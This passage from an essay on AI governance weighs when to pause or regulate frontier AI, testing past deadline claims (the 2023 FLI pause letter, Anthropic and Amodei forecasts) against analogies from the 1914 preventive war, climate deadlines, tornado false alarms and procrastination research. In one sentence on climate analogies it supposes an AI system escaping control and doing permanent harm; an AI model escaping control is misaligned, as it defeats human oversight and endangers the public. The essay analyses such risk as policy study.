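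People can disagree about when the same option closes. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, whoever builds it first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share, so they must make the deal while the result is uncertain. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. He explains why China would accept but says much less about what would make the United States keep its promise. Forethought's timing deals with this problem better, although Forethought admits that making such promises credible would be very difficult.

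Research on algorithms presents another conflict between proposals that both aim to give people more control. Scher and colleagues want to restrict this research quickly because each improvement makes their treaty harder to enforce. Forethought raises the possibility of speeding it up now, so that AI systems have fewer easy improvements left to find when they take over the research and the most rapid period of change is easier to manage.

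Some preparation is useful under several of these plans. Better security would protect the American lead and keep theft from undermining a pause. Verification tools would help with a treaty now or a deal later. But people can focus too much on these shared steps. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists two relevant mistakes: choosing the plan with the least potential for regret instead of the one with the greatest impact, and treating uncertainty as permission to carry on as usual. If a government spent three years on security and verification without deciding whether it was prepared to halt, it might lose both its lead over China and its ability to trace the chips.

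## How deadline claims have fared and been misused

People have attached dates to many claims that time is running out, and some of those dates have passed. Only a few examples come from AI. More come from war and climate policy, where there is also a record of what happened when governments acted on such claims or ignored them.

### The letter that asked for six months

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures. FLI wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. Developers would use the pause to write shared safety rules that outside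 experts could audit.

OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to have independent reviews before training new systems. FLI replied, "That point is now," citing as evidence that models were starting to match people at general tasks and that nobody controlled the race to build bigger ones. It gave no date after which a pause would be too late, so it was claiming that a pause was due, a weaker claim than saying the window for one was about to close.

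The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledges that the governance measures it sought would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", the length of the proposed pause, but suggests that a pause could help build the political will for them. It also argues that six months was not long enough for other countries to catch up.

The companies did not pause. None released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during those six months, but Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists government actions by September, including congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained that no new laws had passed.

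Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected the letter to stop the companies, which he thought were in a "race to the bottom". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he had supported it to publicise experts' fears and see how people responded. The letter did well by that standard. But its failure to produce a pause is poor evidence about whether a pause was possible, since its organiser didn't expect one.

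A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and that FLI's proposals were "more urgent than ever". He may have been right, but readers can't check the claim because he didn't say what would make the proposals less urgent. FLI's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has about 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. Unlike a six-month pause, this ban would not expire on a set date, but someone would have to judge when the conditions are met.

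### What a few quiet years prove

No AI catastrophe has happened since the letter, but this is only weak evidence that its signatories were wrong. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent a year, another puts it at 1 per cent, and a listener thinks they are equally likely to be right. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 73 per cent if the first person is right and 97 per cent if the second is. After three such years, the listener's confidence in the first person should fall only from 50 to 43 per cent. If the first person had put the risk at 60 per cent a year, the listener's confidence in them should fall to 6 per cent.

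A warning that persuades people to prevent a disaster looks mistaken afterwards. A record of warnings about human extinction can contain only warnings that did not come true, because nobody would be left to record one that did.

Smaller claims by the same people are more useful to check. FLI's claim that others couldn't catch up in six months was probably right in 2023, when OpenAI's main rivals took around a year to match GPT-4. The same claim would be much less likely to hold now that Chinese and open-weight developers are only about four to six months behind the leaders.

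### Would the same pause be easier in 2026?

Some of the conditions for a pause have improved. OpenAI and Anthropic have both halted some of their training this year, many AI employees want the means to slow down, and engineers have more detailed designs for verifying a pause. The June export control directive also showed how fast the government can act against a leading company.

But the compute needed to match GPT-4 has fallen about fiftyfold since the letter, if algorithms have improved at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Many more organisations could now break a limit set at GPT-4's level of ability.

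A short pause by the leading American companies is probably more feasible than it was in 2023, because the main thing lacking then was willingness, and the companies have since shown some. FLI asked for a verifiable pause by every key developer, which would also require Chinese companies to take part. Their participation matters more now that they are closer behind the American companies.

### Two other AI dates that have passed

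In July 2023, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps that keep most people from carrying out large biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026 with no publicly known attack of this kind. But his claim was about what AI could do, and there is some evidence for it. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training serious help in making biological weapons. Anthropic did not establish that the model could give such help, and the evidence comes from the company Amodei runs.

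In *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act within 18 months. It warned that if they waited, they might adopt hasty, badly designed rules that held back progress without making anyone safer. By the end of April 2026, when the 18 months ended, the EU had begun applying rules to general-purpose models and California had passed a law on frontier AI, but Congress had not passed one.

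The export control directive came six weeks later. Officials used a power designed for another purpose, so the directive resembled the hasty action that Anthropic had predicted. But this is only one case, and officials might have done the same even if Congress had passed a law. Congress can still pass one, so Anthropic's date was not the last chance to regulate, though it looks reasonable as a warning that late rules would be worse.

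### Fighting now to avoid fighting later

In war, claims that the time to act is running out have sometimes had terrible results. Levy, in *Preventive War*, describes the "better now than later" reasoning of leaders who expect a rival to overtake them and decide to fight while they can still win. A preventive attack is meant to stop a gradual shift in power, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent.

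Leaders are most tempted to start a preventive war when they expect the shift in power against them to be large, fast and permanent, and when they can't find allies or rearm in time to offset it. Their expectations about the future matter at least as much as the present balance of power. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy includes the probability of a future war among the factors that determine how strong the motive is.

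A made-up example shows why the probability of a later war is so important. Suppose a country loses 20 by fighting, whatever the result, and another 100 if it is defeated. It has a 70 per cent chance of winning now but only a 40 per cent chance later. Its expected loss is 50 if it fights now and 80 if it fights later, but if it waits, the later war might never happen. Leaving aside any concessions it might make to keep the peace, the country should fight now only if it thinks the chance of a later war is above 62.5 per cent.

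Now suppose its generals expect a quick victory. They put the cost of fighting at 5, the chance of winning now at 90 per cent and the chance of winning later at 30 per cent. On these figures, fighting now looks better if the chance of a later war is above 20 per cent.

Germany made something like this mistake in 1914. Its military leaders were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but they feared that by 1917, when Russia would have reformed its army and modernised its railways, Germany could not defeat Russia and France together. In the months before the war, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign minister that "there was no alternative to waging a preventive war", according to Mental Floss.

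The Germans had a specific reason and a specific year for their deadline, but they were wrong about how well attacking would work. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argues that Europeans greatly overestimated the advantage of attacking, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders. When conquest seems easy, a small change in the relative size of two armies seems to decide which country survives, so windows of opportunity look larger than they are. The German general staff expected to defeat France within four weeks, but the war lasted more than four years and Germany lost.

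The French general Ferdinand Foch concluded from a misleading calculation that better guns helped the attacker. He imagined 2,000 attackers against 1,000 defenders. If each man fired once a minute, the attackers would fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each fired ten times a minute, they would fire 10,000 more. But the attackers would still fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders, and they would be crossing open ground against men in trenches.

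Van Evera also finds that spokesmen for the German military exaggerated the threat because this benefited their organisation, while some officials privately admitted that Germany was in less danger than the public believed. The government then had trouble controlling the fear. One admiral later explained that nationalist groups had stirred up the public, which then put pressure on the government.

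Scholars disagree about how much fear of decline caused the First World War. John Vasquez, in *Was the first world war a preventive war?*, would call it preventive only if prevention was the primary cause and any others were clearly secondary. Levy cannot think of any war in which the preventive motive alone was enough to cause it.

Declining to fight has sometimes gone badly too. Many people argue that Britain and France should have confronted Germany in 1936, before it finished rearming, instead of fighting it three years later. British leaders thought Germany's growing advantage would be temporary, and hoped to gain time. But the United States never attacked the Soviet Union or China to stop them from getting nuclear weapons, and the nuclear war some Americans feared did not follow.

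Preventive war is a poor model for an AI pause, because a pause kills nobody and governments can end it. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death", a description that does not fit a six-month halt to training. The reasoning of 1914 is much closer to the argument for racing China to superintelligence, or for attacking a rival's data centres. Germany and Russia could not both become stronger relative to each other, but the United States and China could both become safer by pausing. The lesson about overconfidence applies best to AI, because someone who expects a short race or a short pause to settle everything will see more urgency than the facts justify.

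### Twelve years to save the climate

In October 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that global warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Headline writers turned this into a warning that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe.

*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) explains how a range of 12 to 34 years became a deadline. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and later expressed this as a temperature limit. Because peak warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, scientists could convert the limit into a carbon budget, the amount people could still emit, and then estimate how long it would last.

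How long a carbon budget lasts depends on how much risk people accept. The IPCC estimated that a budget of 420 billion tonnes of CO2 would give a two in three chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. At 42 billion tonnes a year, it would last ten years. The budget for an even chance was 580 billion tonnes, which would last nearly 14 years.

Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, call the 12-year deadline "entirely wrong, and oh so right". It is wrong if it means disaster begins in 2030. But the IPCC found that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030, so the next 12 years did matter a great deal.

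An earlier climate deadline has passed. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) discusses a 2017 *Nature* essay in which seven prominent figures in climate policy warned that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions rose or stayed level after 2020. Emissions dipped during the pandemic and then reached new highs. According to the World Meteorological Organization, 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than pre-industrial times. One year doesn't determine the long-term average, but the 1.5°C goal now looks almost unattainable, so the essay was roughly right about that goal. Anyone who took it to mean that action after 2020 would be pointless was wrong, because less warming still does less harm.

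Asayama and colleagues object to deadlines like these for several reasons. Politicians may find ways to extend a deadline instead of meeting it, for example by allowing temperatures to exceed the limit for a while and fall later. They might also "borrow time" by reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth without reducing emissions. A countdown can make people neglect anything without a deadline, including whether a policy is fair. Talk of an emergency can help leaders justify authoritarian measures. If the predicted disaster doesn't arrive on time, people may stop believing climate scientists.

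These dangers are plausible, but Asayama and colleagues do not measure how often they occur. They also credit deadline talk with prompting school strikes and emergency declarations, which many activists would count as successes. Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, objects that climate politics is already built around a temperature target, and finds the warnings of political danger rather conservative.

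An AI deadline could be extended in similar ways. A company that had promised to pause at a certain level of danger could change the test, or say that a new model was only an update. An AI deadline is also much harder to calculate than a climate deadline, because AI has nothing like a carbon budget. Nobody can measure how much more training would be dangerous. But missing an AI deadline might matter more. Climate damage mostly grows as temperatures rise, whereas a single AI system that escaped control might do permanent harm, so an AI deadline could mark a real point of no return.

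### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Weather researchers have tested whether false alarms undermine later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compares deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States where different shares of tornado warnings were false. It uses a regression to separate the effect of false alarms from other influences.

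Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms. When the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. False alarms had about as large an effect as how much notice people got. They concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties either by issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes or by issuing fewer to avoid false alarms.

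Their data show casualties, though, not whether individuals ignored warnings. Some surveys find that people in counties with more false alarms are less likely to take shelter, while others find no such link. Any effect is harder to explain because people have little idea how often warnings in their own county are false. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter also found little sign of the effect in *Crying Wolf* (1998), a study of how residents of the Carolinas responded when two hurricanes threatened the coast in one summer.

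Warnings can also come too early. Tornado warnings reduce deaths most when they give 10 to 15 minutes' notice. With much longer notice, deaths have been higher than with no warning at all, possibly because people decide the warning was a false alarm when no tornado comes right away.

Even a sensible policy can produce many false alarms. Suppose that responding to a warning costs 10 and completely prevents a disaster that would cost 100. Responding is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent, so nearly nine in ten responses could be unnecessary. If the disaster would cost 1,000, nearly 99 in 100 could be. People who issue warnings should give the probability, because an audience that has heard "10 per cent" has less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens.

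Tornado warnings are only a rough guide to AI warnings. The same agency issues tornado warnings repeatedly, and residents soon find out whether a tornado came. AI warnings come from many people with different records, cover periods of years, and often can't be checked. The public might not distinguish between the people making them, so one person's careless forecast could damage everyone else's credibility.

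### "It will be easier later" as an excuse

People can also use the idea that later will be better as an excuse to avoid doing something. In *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), the economist George Akerlof describes needing to send a box of clothes from India, where he was living, to a friend in the United States. He expected the job to take a whole day, and every morning for more than eight months he decided to do it the next day.

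Akerlof's explanation is that the effort of doing something today feels slightly larger than the same effort tomorrow. Suppose that a job costs c whenever someone does it, that waiting one more period costs x, and that doing it immediately feels more costly by a fraction δ. The person will put it off whenever

δc > x.

Suppose the job costs 10, each week's delay costs 0.2 and δ is 5 per cent. The person compares 0.5 (5 per cent of 10) with 0.2 and waits, and makes the same choice every week. After a year, the delay has cost 10.4, more than the job itself, although no single week's decision was a large mistake.

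Drafting a law to halt AI training fits this pattern well, because it would take a legislature a lot of unpleasant work and one more month of delay hardly changes anything.

*Doing It Now or Later* (1999), by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, examines what happens when people know that they procrastinate. In one example, a student has to miss one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week, with values to her of 3, 5, 8 and 13. She gives future losses half the weight of present ones. On the first Saturday, missing the film is a loss of 3, while missing next week's seems a loss of only 2.5, so she waits. She waits twice more for the same reason and misses the best film.

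A student who knows her own habits can see that if she doesn't write the report by the second Saturday, she will leave it until the last one. She therefore writes it that day. Knowing her weakness reduces her loss from 13 to 5, though writing the report on the first Saturday would have been better still.

Self-knowledge can backfire when the temptation is to enjoy something too soon. Suppose the student can see only one of the four films. If she doesn't know her weakness, she waits until the third Saturday. But if she knows she will give in before the best film anyway, she sees the worst one on the first Saturday. An AI company that expects to give in to commercial pressure halfway through a long pause may likewise see little point in starting one.

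Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) found that students who had to meet evenly spaced deadlines for three papers got better marks than students who set their own deadlines. This gives some support for having a law set the conditions for an AI pause instead of letting each company choose its own, although writing student papers is very different from training AI.

Politicians have another reason to wait. Levy notes that elected leaders face the consequences of acting now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. A president who halted AI training would be blamed for the lost investment, while a later president might face the accident that the halt would have prevented.

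Climate policy shows how much harder delay can make a task. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2019* calculated that if serious cuts had begun in 2010, emissions would have had to fall by 3.3 per cent a year to keep warming to 1.5°C. Starting in 2020, they had to fall by 7.6 per cent a year. Solar panels became much cheaper during that decade, which made some of the work easier, but the required annual cut still more than doubled.

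### Arguments for delay

William Lamb and colleagues, in *Discourses of climate delay* (2020), sort arguments for doing little about the climate into four groups. Each has a close equivalent in AI:

- Someone else should act first. In AI, the someone else is usually China.
- Minor changes are enough, such as voluntary promises or technology that has yet to arrive. The White House accord is voluntary, and some developers expect future AI to solve the alignment problem.
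- Acting would do too much harm. People can always find a drawback in a proposed pause, and may insist on one that has none.
- Change is impossible, or it is already too late. People who say that nobody can stop AI make it less likely that anyone will try.

An argument that fits one of these groups can still be right. Lamb and colleagues accept that people can make such arguments in good faith and that some contain truth. China's actions do matter for an American pause, and better AI could make safety research more productive.

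What people who favour waiting do in the meantime is more revealing. Someone who expects better verification tools by 2029 should be paying for engineers to build them, or at least supporting others who do. Someone waiting for more evidence should be able to describe that evidence and say what they would do if they got it.

In early 2023, OpenAI wrote that limits on the growth of compute might be important "at some point". Its reply to the employees' statement in July 2026 was no more specific, although AI had become far more capable by then. Its two-week pause in training this summer counts in its favour, since a company that was only making excuses would have had little reason to stop.

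### Telling a sound claim from a tactical one

A timing claim is easier to trust if the speaker explains what will change and when, and names a result that would prove the claim wrong. It also helps to know what the speaker gains if people believe it.

| Claim | What will change | Date | What would count against it | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German generals, 1914 | Russia completes its army reforms and railways | 1917 | Delays in Russia, or signs that Germany could still defend itself | A larger role for the army |
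| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Developers race to build systems that nobody can control | None | Nothing stated | Attention for its cause |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Late rules are hasty and badly designed | April 2026 | Well-designed rules passed after that date | Rules that it prefers and its rivals must follow |
| Activists with the 12-year deadline | Warming reaches 1.5°C | 2030 | Warming reaches 1.5°C much later | Faster cuts in emissions |
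| OpenAI, 2023 and 2026 | Not specified | "At some point" | Nothing stated | Freedom to keep developing its models |

The German generals named a mechanism and a date and were still disastrously wrong. Such details mainly make a claim possible to check. They don't show whether an option would work, whether it is needed or what damage it would do.

A speaker's interests don't settle whether a claim is true, either. Campaigners may attract donations by raising alarm, and AI companies can make money by calling for patience, but either could be right. Claims are more credible when speakers act against their own interests. Anthropic's claim that AI development should slow down is more credible because the company postponed its own training, even though outsiders can't check the details. The claim would be more credible still if Anthropic had delayed long enough for a competitor to overtake it.

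People should also be suspicious of a date that moves without explanation. Forecasts ought to change when new evidence arrives, but someone who said in 2023 that a pause would be easier in three years should now be able to list what has become easier. Likewise, someone who said then that the last chance was a year away should be able to explain why they are still campaigning.

A sound claim for acting early might be that the government will need more than six months to halt a dangerous training run unless Congress passes a law by the end of 2027. The claim would be wrong if officials stopped a run within a week in a realistic drill, without any new law. A sound claim for waiting might be that inspectors will be able to find a secret training run on 1,000 chips by 2029. Governments could test that in 2028 by hiding such a run and asking inspectors to find it.
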